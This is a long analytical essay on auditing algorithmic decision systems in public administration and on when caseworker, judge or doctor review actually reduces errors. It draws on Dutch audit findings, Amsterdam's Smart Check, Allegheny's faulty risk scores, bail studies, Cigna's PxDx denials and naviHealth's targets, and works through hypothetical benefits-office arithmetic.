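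An operator can have good reasons to keep a flawed system running while repairing it. *Algoritmes getoetst* describes an earlier risk model that sent caseworkers the riskiest applications for childcare and other benefits, up to the number they had time to check manually. The benefits department suspended the model in July 2020 because it did not meet data protection rules, and the data protection authority found its use of nationality discriminatory. Without the model, the department needed more staff to do the same checks. Stopping was right if the alternative was discrimination, but an evaluator who recommends stopping a system should say who will do the work afterwards.

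A regulator's finding about one model also doesn't necessarily change what other agencies do. DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the same authority, looking back on 2023, warned that discriminatory algorithms were still widely used across government despite parliament's inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's later and wider study, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), covered 433 AI systems that 70 organisations reported they were using or had used. The organisations had listed only 5% of these systems in the public Algorithm Register. For 35% of the systems in use, they didn't know whether the system was meeting expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals in advance. For more than half of the systems, they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. About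 two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes, so a missing risk assessment may often matter little. But the organisations classified the systems themselves, and the Court concluded that they had an incentive to choose a low risk category.

Algemene Rekenkamer's *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (2026), the auditors' answers to parliament, again covers the police. It concerns iTrechter, a system in which the police use profiles based partly on personal data. The police could justify the characteristics in the profiles that the auditors examined, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination. They also had a prosecutor assess the reasons for each profile. But they had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral characteristic disadvantages one group, and for about half the profiles they had not explicitly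 explained why they needed the personal data.

The police had also not carried out a data protection assessment for iTrechter. The 2022 audit had found the same omission in their Criminality Anticipation System, which forecast where and when incidents were likely. Fixing that system evidently did not lead the police to carry out the assessment for the next one. The police have since discontinued the forecasting system, according to a headline linked from NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems; risks often unclear* (2024), but that doesn't establish that the audit was the reason.

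Local governments get less of this scrutiny. *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) found that only a few local audit bodies examined AI systems, and only sporadically. Outsiders assessing a municipal benefits office may have little information beyond what the municipality publishes.

### What a public register leaves out

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested how far such published information goes. They worked with eight people: four municipal employees, two from an ombudsman's office, which mediates between citizens and the municipality, and two from campaigning organisations. The municipality, which the researchers don't name, listed 18 systems in use and two it had retired. The study concerned one of these, Avola, which applies coded benefit rules and recommends whether an applicant is eligible. A caseworker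 makes the decision.

The researchers drew a map of Avola from the register and some public documents, and six of the participants added what they thought was missing. The researchers then used the combined map for a safety analysis borrowed from engineering. They listed the losses to prevent, such as wrongly denying someone a benefit. They traced who controls each part of the process and what information comes back to them. Finally, they looked for points where someone could act wrongly or fail to act, and worked out how that could cause one of these losses.

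| What the register discloses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers have the final say | How much time they have, and what happens when they disagree with Avola |
| Citizens can complain | How staff handle complaints, and whether anyone looks for patterns in them |
| The municipality has done two impact assessments | Who took part, what they found and which software version they covered |
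| Avola applies certain articles of law | How the software implements them, and how often the result is wrong |

The municipality gave the researchers one of the two assessments, the one on fundamental rights, and they found no evidence of a rights violation in it. Under error metrics, the municipality had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", but it had not tracked them. An ombudsman who obtained the document through a freedom of information request could not learn from it how many people Avola wrongly classed as ineligible.

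The participants noticed different things about the map. Municipal staff added the politicians who commission and approve the system. The campaigners asked about technical details and added more complaint channels. One of the ombudsman's staff said the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. One participant suggested that caseworkers might hesitate to disagree with Avola because they would have to write a justification for quality-control staff.

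These are possible hazards, and the study did not measure how often any of them occurs. The group also did not include benefit applicants, front-line caseworkers or Avola's developers. A caseworker could probably have easily told the researchers whether the justification form deters her. The register was still useful, because without it the campaigners would have had nothing specific to ask about.

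### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam involved affected people while developing Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025. The city's team tested an early version on past cases and found that the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The team reduced the difference by reweighting the training data, then ran a trial on real applications in 2023.

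The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, objected to the project. Its members doubted that the city should use such a model on welfare applicants at all, a question no bias test can settle. The city ran the pilot anyway. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city then abandoned it.

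The council of welfare recipients could not stop Smart Check, but the pilot results could, because the city had decided to review them before rolling the model out. A bias test on old cases had suggested that the model was ready. An evaluator who arrived two years after launch, as national auditors often do, would have found that caseworkers already relied on the model and that the city had reasons to defend it.

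### How much independence matters

The usual argument for independent evaluation is that people don't look hard for faults in something they built, bought or promised to their superiors. Several of these cases support it. The municipality that used Avola saw no need to count its errors, and the Dutch organisations vouched for their own systems after those systems had failed audits. Yorke's experiment shows that an evaluator with a reason to prefer 79% over 70% could report the higher figure without falsifying anything.

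Defenders of in-house evaluation correctly reply that outsiders often can't see enough and don't know the work well enough to interpret what they see. The New York students could count missing audits but not violations. An outside auditor in the benefits office might treat every override as a sign that the software was wrong, even though some caseworkers override outputs to make up for forms the intake clerk filled in badly.

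But evaluators can have access and still be independent. In the Wisconsin and Colorado trials described earlier, researchers worked with a court and a child-protection agency, obtained individual records and published results that were not uniformly favourable to the software. These trials needed the organisations' cooperation, so the organisations with most to hide may never take part in one. Legal powers to demand information help with this problem, although the passport-photo case shows that an auditor can't obtain information that the audited body doesn't have.

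Independence therefore matters most in choosing the sample, deciding which cases to leave out and publishing the result, while knowledge of the work matters most in deciding where to look. It is more useful to assign these jobs accordingly than to ask which quality matters more overall. Neither helps much if nobody has to act on the finding. In New York, for example, an employer can publish a very poor impact ratio and keep using the tool.

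In the invented benefits office, caseworkers and appeals officers could list the kinds of claim that seem to go wrong, such as those from people on four-week pay. An outside auditor draws a random sample of refusals plus extra cases of those kinds, and reports the two separately so that the extra cases don't distort the overall error rate. The office's contract with the vendor gives her access to the software's rules, and her own contract lets her publish without the office's consent. Before she starts, the office commits to a limit. For example, if she finds more than 10 wrong refusals in a random sample of 200, the software stops recommending refusals and caseworkers decide those claims themselves until the vendor has fixed the fault. The office must also set aside enough staff time for this, or it will be tempted to dispute the auditor's count.

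## When review by staff reduces errors and when it does not

Caseworkers in the invented benefits office review all 100,000 claims a year. In each review, the caseworker reads the system's output, forms her own view of the claim, compares the two, and then accepts or overrides the output.

The hotel cleaner's wrong refusal could go uncorrected at any of the last three steps. The caseworker may check only that the paperwork is complete, without judging the case herself. She may judge it from the same monthly total that the software used, and so reach the same result. Or she may notice the two paydays but accept the refusal because an override takes an hour of paperwork. In all three cases, the office's records would show that a caseworker reviewed the output and agreed with it.

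### Following too much, too little or selectively

Automation bias can mean following a wrong output or missing a problem that the software didn't flag. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calls these errors of commission and errors of omission. The caseworker makes an error of commission if she confirms the software's refusal of the cleaner's claim even though the tax record lists two paydays. She makes an error of omission if she looks only for warnings and so pays a claimant who has moved abroad, as the software recommended.

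The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, where people who have seen the software make mistakes ignore it even when it is right. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosing an illness, and algorithm aversion in forecasting tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. A claimant's income is knowable, so automation bias may be the bigger danger in the benefits office, though this is a guess based on the type of task.

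Staff can also show selective adherence, which means accepting outputs more readily when they fit a stereotype or an existing belief. In one set of experiments, participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They showed no general automation bias, but they tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The selective pattern did not appear in a repeat with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result depends on the timing of the experiment.

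### How many mistakes reviewers can afford

Whether review lowers the number of wrong decisions depends on three quantities. The error rate, e, is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, h, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The false-override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change.

1. Reviewers leave some wrong outputs in place. As a share of all cases, these come to e(1 − h).
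2. They also turn some correct outputs into wrong decisions, which adds (1 − e)f.
3. The error rate after review is therefore e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f.
4. Without review it would have been e. Review helps only if the new errors, (1 − e)f, are fewer than the corrected ones, he. Dividing by (1 − e) gives the condition: f must be below he/(1 − e).

In the invented office, 5% of the 100,000 outputs are wrong. Suppose caseworkers review every output, correct 40% of the wrong ones and wrongly change 2% of the correct ones. They fix 2,000 errors and add 1,900, which leaves 4,900 wrong decisions instead of 5,000. That is 1,000 reviews for each error avoided. If the caseworkers wrongly changed more than about 2.1% of the correct outputs, they would add more errors than they fixed.

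The next table keeps the caseworkers' two rates the same and changes only the software.

| Wrong outputs per 100,000 | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions after review | Review helps if f is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8,000 | 1,600 | 13,600 | 10.0% |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 4,900 | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,980 | 2,580 | 0.4% |

In the last row, the vendor has cut the software's errors by four-fifths, and the same review process now more than doubles the number of wrong decisions. Real caseworkers might override the software less once they notice it has improved. If they don't, the office could lose much of the benefit of better software.

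Review reduces the number of errors exactly when more than half of all overrides are right, and this form of the condition is easier to check. The caseworkers in the example override 3,900 outputs and are right about 2,000 of them, or 51%. An auditor can estimate this share by re-examining a random sample of overrides, without knowing how many errors the software makes. With a sample of 200, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so she could identify a very good or very bad review process but could not tell whether one this close to 50% reduces errors. To estimate the detection rate, she would also have to sample the outputs that caseworkers accepted.

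As with needless detentions and offences, the total doesn't show how bad each kind of error is. If the 2,000 corrections restore wrongly refused benefits and the 1,900 new errors are payments to people slightly above the income limit, many people would value the review more than a fall of 100 errors suggests. The formula also assumes that an override produces the right decision, but a caseworker may notice that an award is too low and replace it with one that is too high.

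### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out faint signals from noise, helps explain these numbers. In this model, the system's output on each claim makes the caseworker suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs make her more suspicious on average, but some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. If her suspicion exceeds a threshold, she overrides the output.

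A caseworker's results depend on how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and on her threshold for overriding them. Teaching her to read pay records can improve her ability to tell them apart. A memo urging staff to challenge the software more often changes only the threshold, which raises both the detection rate and the false-override rate. The following figures are for one invented caseworker whose ability stays the same. They assume that her suspicion follows a bell curve for correct outputs and another of the same width for wrong ones, and that 5,000 of 100,000 outputs are wrong.

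| Willingness to override | Detection rate | False-override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0.4% | about 4,390 |
| Medium | 40% | 2.0% | 4,900 |
| High | 60% | 6.1% | about 7,790 |

In this case, the memo would increase the total number of errors. The caseworker would catch more of the software's mistakes, but she would introduce far more by changing correct outputs, which outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1.

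The same arithmetic shows why rare errors get through. If this caseworker sets her threshold to make as few wrong decisions as possible, she will catch about 23% of wrong outputs when 5% of outputs are wrong, but only about 5% of them when 1% are wrong. In the second case there are 99 correct outputs for every wrong one, so even a rather suspicious one is usually correct. She would therefore miss about 95% of the errors even if she paid full attention. Boredom may make her miss more. If she reviews 40 claims a day, she will see only about two wrong outputs a week, and checking carefully will usually seem like a waste of time.

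A low detection rate therefore does not prove that staff are careless. To raise it without adding many new errors, the office has to give caseworkers better evidence or send them a smaller set of claims in which errors are more common.

### Call workers who corrected faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test of whether staff notice wrong outputs in real work. From August 2016, staff on the county's child-welfare hotline saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to send someone to investigate a family. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, the case was labelled "mandatory", and the call worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

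For part of that time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so some of the scores on the screen were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores for 11,802 referrals and compared both sets of scores with what the call workers did.

The workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the score should have been higher, and about 30% otherwise. If a family should have carried the mandatory label, the workers were about equally likely to send it for investigation whatever score they saw. The investigators' findings support these decisions. After a visit, investigators offered services to more than half of the families in the 11 to 15 band whose score was too low, and to 15% of the others in that band.

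The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Workers sent investigators to 66% of all families with a mandatory label and to 57% of those labelled by mistake, though some of the mislabelled families may have deserved a visit for other reasons. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged overrides, but the study can't separate that effect from the influence of the score itself.

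These percentages are not detection and false-override rates, because no one knows the right decision for every family. The researchers could tell when the displayed score differed from the one the model should have produced, but even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction.

The conditions also made it easier for staff to correct errors. Call workers could look up the correct family history in the county's records, while the model was using zeros in its place. They had learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The tool did not display its inputs. If it had, the workers might have discovered the fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped consulting the records.

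### Judges who would do better by flipping a coin

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city were much less successful when they overrode software recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode the software's recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

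A judge and the software may differ because one is more lenient, so the researchers compared them at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 160 of the 800 miss court or are arrested for a new crime. The software would also release 800, choosing those with the lowest risk scores. If 140 of them would miss court or be arrested, the judge's disagreements with the software have led to 20 extra cases of misconduct.

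The selective labels problem arises here too, because the judge detained some of the 800 defendants the software would have released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers extrapolated from how those defendants behaved on release to estimate the software's results.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the software, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of judges could have achieved less misconduct by choosing at random.

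The better and worse judges overrode the software about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so an administrator could not have told them apart by their override rates. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the software lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to overreact after hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. They then detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

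These results depend heavily on the extrapolation. Without it, the share of judges who do worse than the software could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Several other ways of extrapolating gave similar results, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best 10% reliably, so a court can't let only those judges override the software. The judges also had little chance to gather information that the software lacked. They usually made up their minds from a written report, before a video hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes.

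The finding is compatible with the Wisconsin trial, in which the formula alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues set the software to release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. The Wisconsin researchers tested the formula's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. Software can rank defendants well and still recommend restrictions for too many of them.

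### When an override is not a mistake

Counting false overrides requires agreement on what the decision is for. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city are allowed to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, so it is reasonable to judge them by those outcomes. Sentencing judges also have other legitimate goals.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines a tool that Virginia introduced in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. Defendants who scored just low enough to be recommended for a sentence without jail or prison received sentences about 23% shorter than those who just missed the cutoff. But judges followed fewer than half of all such recommendations, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending.

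One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of new crime, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less culpable. If judges had followed the tool in every case, the probability of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual relative increase was 4 points. In the later journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for young people. Someone who counts every lenient sentence for a high-scoring 19-year-old as an error assumes that predicted risk should determine the sentence.

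Different goals do not justify every departure from the tool's scores. In the courts where the tool had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons other than believing it. Several told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. A low risk score gives the judge some protection if the person reoffends. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%, which is consistent with the recommendation partly protecting judges from the consequences of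 leniency.

Career pressure can also push judges towards detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of automation bias, because a judge may doubt a recommendation and still follow it to protect her career.

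### Reviewers who knew that the software could discriminate

Review might work better if staff know what to look for. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. In mid-2023, each participant made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

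One group decided alone. Another received recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The last group received recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned this group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. The screen also listed a separate grade for each characteristic, so participants could see that the model marked applicants up for being men and down for being women.

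The warning made no detectable difference to how much people relied on the software. Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Participants who decided without the software slightly favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into a preference for men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

Participants followed both models only weakly, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion. Even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But this weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination, so a reviewer who rejects nearly half of a model's recommendations can still pass on its bias.

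The experiment provides little support for selective adherence, although the paper's conclusion suggests that participants followed the generic model more when it shared their preferences. In the analysis, the software added its own bias to participants' choices, but their own preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, affected those choices about as much with either model as with none.

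EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That is a reasonable reading of the experiment, but the stakes were a few euros and the participants never met the applicants. Most would also have earned more by always following either model, so they had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice. Real employers may create a similar incentive. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

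### When the reviewer reads only a summary

Language models can affect review even when they make no recommendation, because staff may use them to summarise the case file. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on or with AI in British public services, focusing on support for children with special educational needs. Several said that council staff were secretly pasting internal case notes into ChatGPT and similar tools. One estimated that more than a thousand people a month were using ChatGPT on their council's network. The interviews do not establish how often a bad summary leads to a wrong decision.

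Allegheny's call workers could correct a faulty score because they had another source to compare it with. A caseworker who reads only a summary has no other source for what it leaves out. In the hotel cleaner's case, a summary might read, "One employer, wages for the month above the limit." This would be accurate, but without the two pay dates even an excellent caseworker would have no reason to object.

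Suppose that in half of the invented office's 5,000 wrong outputs, the fact that would expose the error is missing from the summary. Caseworkers catch none of these and still catch 40% of the rest, so their overall detection rate falls from 40% to 20%. They fix 1,000 errors, but if they still wrongly change 2% of correct outputs, they add 1,900. The office ends up with 5,900 wrong decisions, 900 more than if nobody had reviewed the outputs.

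A good summary could also improve review. If it listed each payment with its date, a caseworker might quickly notice a payment she would have missed on page 30 of the file. Newer models may leave out fewer important facts, but rarer omissions are harder for staff to catch, for the reasons above. The office's pilot could show which effect is larger if caseworkers decided some randomly chosen claims from summaries and the rest from the full file.

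## What staff need in order to overrule a system

A caseworker in the hypothetical benefits office can correct a wrong refusal only if she has enough colleagues to share the work, enough time for each claim, practice in spotting the software's typical mistakes, access to the case file, the authority to overrule the software, and a manager who won't punish her for doing so. The office controls all six, mostly through its budget and targets, so an assessor can check them before the system launches.

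*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), examines twelve mistaken assumptions that organisations make about staff review. The EDPS checks how EU institutions handle personal data. The table applies six of these assumptions to the hotel cleaner's claim, in which the software counted wages from two paydays as one month's pay.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the invented office |
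|---|---|
| The software will pass unusual cases to a person | It treats the two paydays as an ordinary month and raises no alert |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | The caseworker confirms every refusal she sees |
| People and software together do better than either alone | She wrongly changes correct outputs and misses the wrong ones |
| An explanation helps staff to notice errors | A neat line, "wages above limit", makes the wrong total look settled |
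| Staff know when to step in | Nobody has told her whether she may question a wage figure |
| Review makes up for weak software | Managers put off fixing the calculation because caseworkers will catch the errors |

The EDPS illustrates each assumption with a case in which it failed, from welfare offices to airliner cockpits. These cases don't show how often the assumptions fail.

The paper also adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need the relevant information, the freedom to act on it, a way to change the decision, and the intention to protect the people affected. Even the intention depends partly on the employer, because a conscientious caseworker may stop looking for errors if her manager counts only finished claims.

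### Enough reviewers and enough time

The number of reviewers an office needs depends on how much time it allows for each case. Suppose a full-time caseworker in the invented office spends 1,500 hours a year on reviews.

| Time per review | Hours for 100,000 claims | Full-time caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 33 | 0.02 |
| 2 minutes | 3,333 | 2.2 |
| 10 minutes | 16,667 | 11.1 |
| 30 minutes | 50,000 | 33.3 |

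In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reporters relied on internal records and interviews with former employees. Cigna's system, PxDx, compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two don't match Cigna's list, a company doctor signs the denial. Former employees said that doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files, and one doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months.

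At that pace, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full working time of about 70 doctors. Alan Muney, who led the team that created the system, told the reporters that reviewing each denial manually would mean hiring many more medical directors.

Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process for paying doctors faster and accused the media of misrepresenting it. In a longer statement, Cigna said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically approves 94% of the claims it checks. Cigna also maintained that medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match. But the statement gives no alternative figure for the time they spend, and Cigna did not dispute the 1.2 seconds in any of the four objections it later sent to ProPublica.

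The 94% measures how often the software finds nothing wrong, not how doctors handled the rest. Cigna could argue that a doctor has nothing left to consider once the codes don't match. In that case the doctor's signature adds nothing, and an assessor should treat the denials as fully automated. The EDPS recommends presuming that decisions are fully automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

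A federal judge was also unconvinced by the signatures. Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. The judge held that letting an algorithm decide while a director "pushes the button" conflicts with that promise (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). At that stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. He also found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six patients who sued. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), so the court has yet to rule on what the doctors did.

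Even much longer reviews can be too short. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They were happier looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make or concentrating on borderline marks. But some also chose tests that were easy and pleasant to grade, which may not be the ones with the most errors.

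An office without enough staff time to review every claim thoroughly should therefore choose which claims to review, rather than leave each caseworker to improvise. If caseworkers in the invented office spent 30 minutes on each of 20,000 selected claims, they would need 10,000 hours, compared with 16,667 hours to spend ten minutes on every claim. But nobody would check the other 80,000. The EDPS warns that selective review can miss errors that affect particular groups, so the office would also need to check a random sample of the claims it had not selected.

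### Practice with known mistakes

The EDPS recommends that training include examples of wrong outputs and instructions on what to do about them. It cites laboratory research on process control in which direct experience of failures during training reduced automation bias.

Job experience alone doesn't seem to be enough. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, both experienced and inexperienced radiologists were significantly less accurate. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes a 2008 laboratory study in which participants had to identify faulty advice from software that had previously worked well. All of them failed, to some extent, to gather the information they needed to check the advice.

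Warnings alone may not help either. The warning in the European Commission's experiment made no detectable difference to how much people relied on the software. Caseworkers in the benefits office could instead practise on pay records with two paydays in one month.

It is uncertain whether this training would work for caseworkers, because the supporting research comes from laboratories and other occupations. The office could find out by training a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers, then giving all of them the same test claims without telling them which claims are tests.

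X-ray security screeners already face such tests during normal work. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into their images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows whether the screener caught each one. If the benefits office mixed 200 wrong test outputs into the year's work and caseworkers corrected 80, it could directly estimate the detection rate at 40%, give or take about seven percentage points. It would also need to include correct test outputs, because otherwise a caseworker who overrode everything would get a perfect score. The test errors would have to resemble real ones, and someone would have to remove the test claims before they led to letters or payments.

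### The file behind the output

A reviewer who sees only a system's output can do little more than judge whether it looks plausible. Cigna's doctors could judge even less if, as the former employees say, they never saw patients' records. Cigna refused to pay for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician, on the grounds that the test was medically unnecessary. It paid after an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified.

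Having the file isn't always enough, however. Before the outside review, a second Cigna doctor had the information in front of him but applied a rule that made it useless. He upheld the refusal on the ground that van Terheyden's records showed no previous deficiency, though van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test.

Some organisations give staff an explanation of the system's output instead of the file. The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. They chose less accurately when the software gave them a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites research in which simple explanations reduced overreliance on the system, especially when tasks were difficult. An explanation can help a caseworker find the relevant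 page of the file, but if it is convincing, she may decide not to check the file.

Another option is to show the caseworker the software's recommendation only after she has read the file and recorded her own decision. The EDPS suggests this for work that isn't urgent, since it makes automation bias easier to detect. It takes longer, because she has to work through claims she could otherwise have confirmed quickly. An office could reserve it for the claims where a mistake would do the most harm.

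### Authority and the paperwork of disagreement

Staff can have formal authority to overrule a system and still be told informally not to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. An assessor who read only the procedure would have concluded that advisers made the final decision.

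Paperwork can discourage overrides even where they are allowed. Many procedures require staff to justify an override in writing but let them accept an output with a click. The EDPS itself suggests that operators may need to explain why they rejected an output, but it suggests no matching requirement for accepting one. Allegheny's call workers likewise needed a supervisor's approval to go against a mandatory label but not to follow it. One participant in the Avola study suspected that written justifications made caseworkers hesitate.

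In the invented office, a caseworker who spends ten minutes on each claim can finish 40 in a day of six hours and 40 minutes. If an override takes an additional hour of paperwork, she finishes six fewer claims for each override. Across the office, 3,900 overrides a year would take 3,900 additional hours, or the time of 2.6 full-time caseworkers. If the office had hired eleven people on the basis of ten minutes per claim, they would have no time left for overrides.

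Some paperwork for overrides can be useful, because written reasons help a colleague check them and, where most overrides are wrong, discouraging them reduces errors. But an hour of paperwork deters a busy caseworker with a good reason as much as one with a bad reason. The office could use a short form with a list of common reasons, and ask for the same form in a random 5% of acceptances, so that caseworkers could no longer avoid questions simply by agreeing with the software. With 96,100 acceptances a year, that would add about 4,800 forms, which would take about 400 hours at five minutes each.

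### Targets that punish disagreement

naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, made agreement with its software a performance target. The company managed nursing-home care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to America's public health insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how long each patient would need to stay. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, followed one patient whose predicted stay was 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited this estimate in asserting that she no longer met the coverage criteria, and two days later she received a payment denial.

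STAT later obtained documents about the targets. Case managers had to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and within 1% in 2023, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Staff who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager said the company fired her for both missing the target and falling behind on paperwork. *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), from the Association of Health Care Journalists, reports that case managers who argued for more time had little success because the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm.

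STAT's summary of its *Denied by AI* series for the Online Journalism Awards calls the 1% an overall target, which may mean that it applied to the average rather than to each patient. Even then, it would leave very little room for longer stays. Suppose a case manager has 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 16.6 days, for a total of 332 days. A 1% margin is 3.3 days, so if one patient needs four extra days, the case manager misses the target unless another patient leaves early.

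UnitedHealth denied that it used nH Predict to decide coverage. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only" and help plan a patient's discharge. The government's criteria may well have formally governed every decision, but a case manager who could lose her job for departing from an estimate had a strong reason to treat it as a limit. The targets alone don't show how many patients left too early. Finding that out would require comparing patients' discharge dates with their medical needs.

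A target can have this effect without mentioning the software. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data, and staff were formally responsible for checking the resulting debts. The EDPS reports that many employees processed debt notices without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Cigna says the directors had no incentive to deny claims, and ProPublica did not report one, but opening a file would still have slowed them down.

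### Work that people can do well for years

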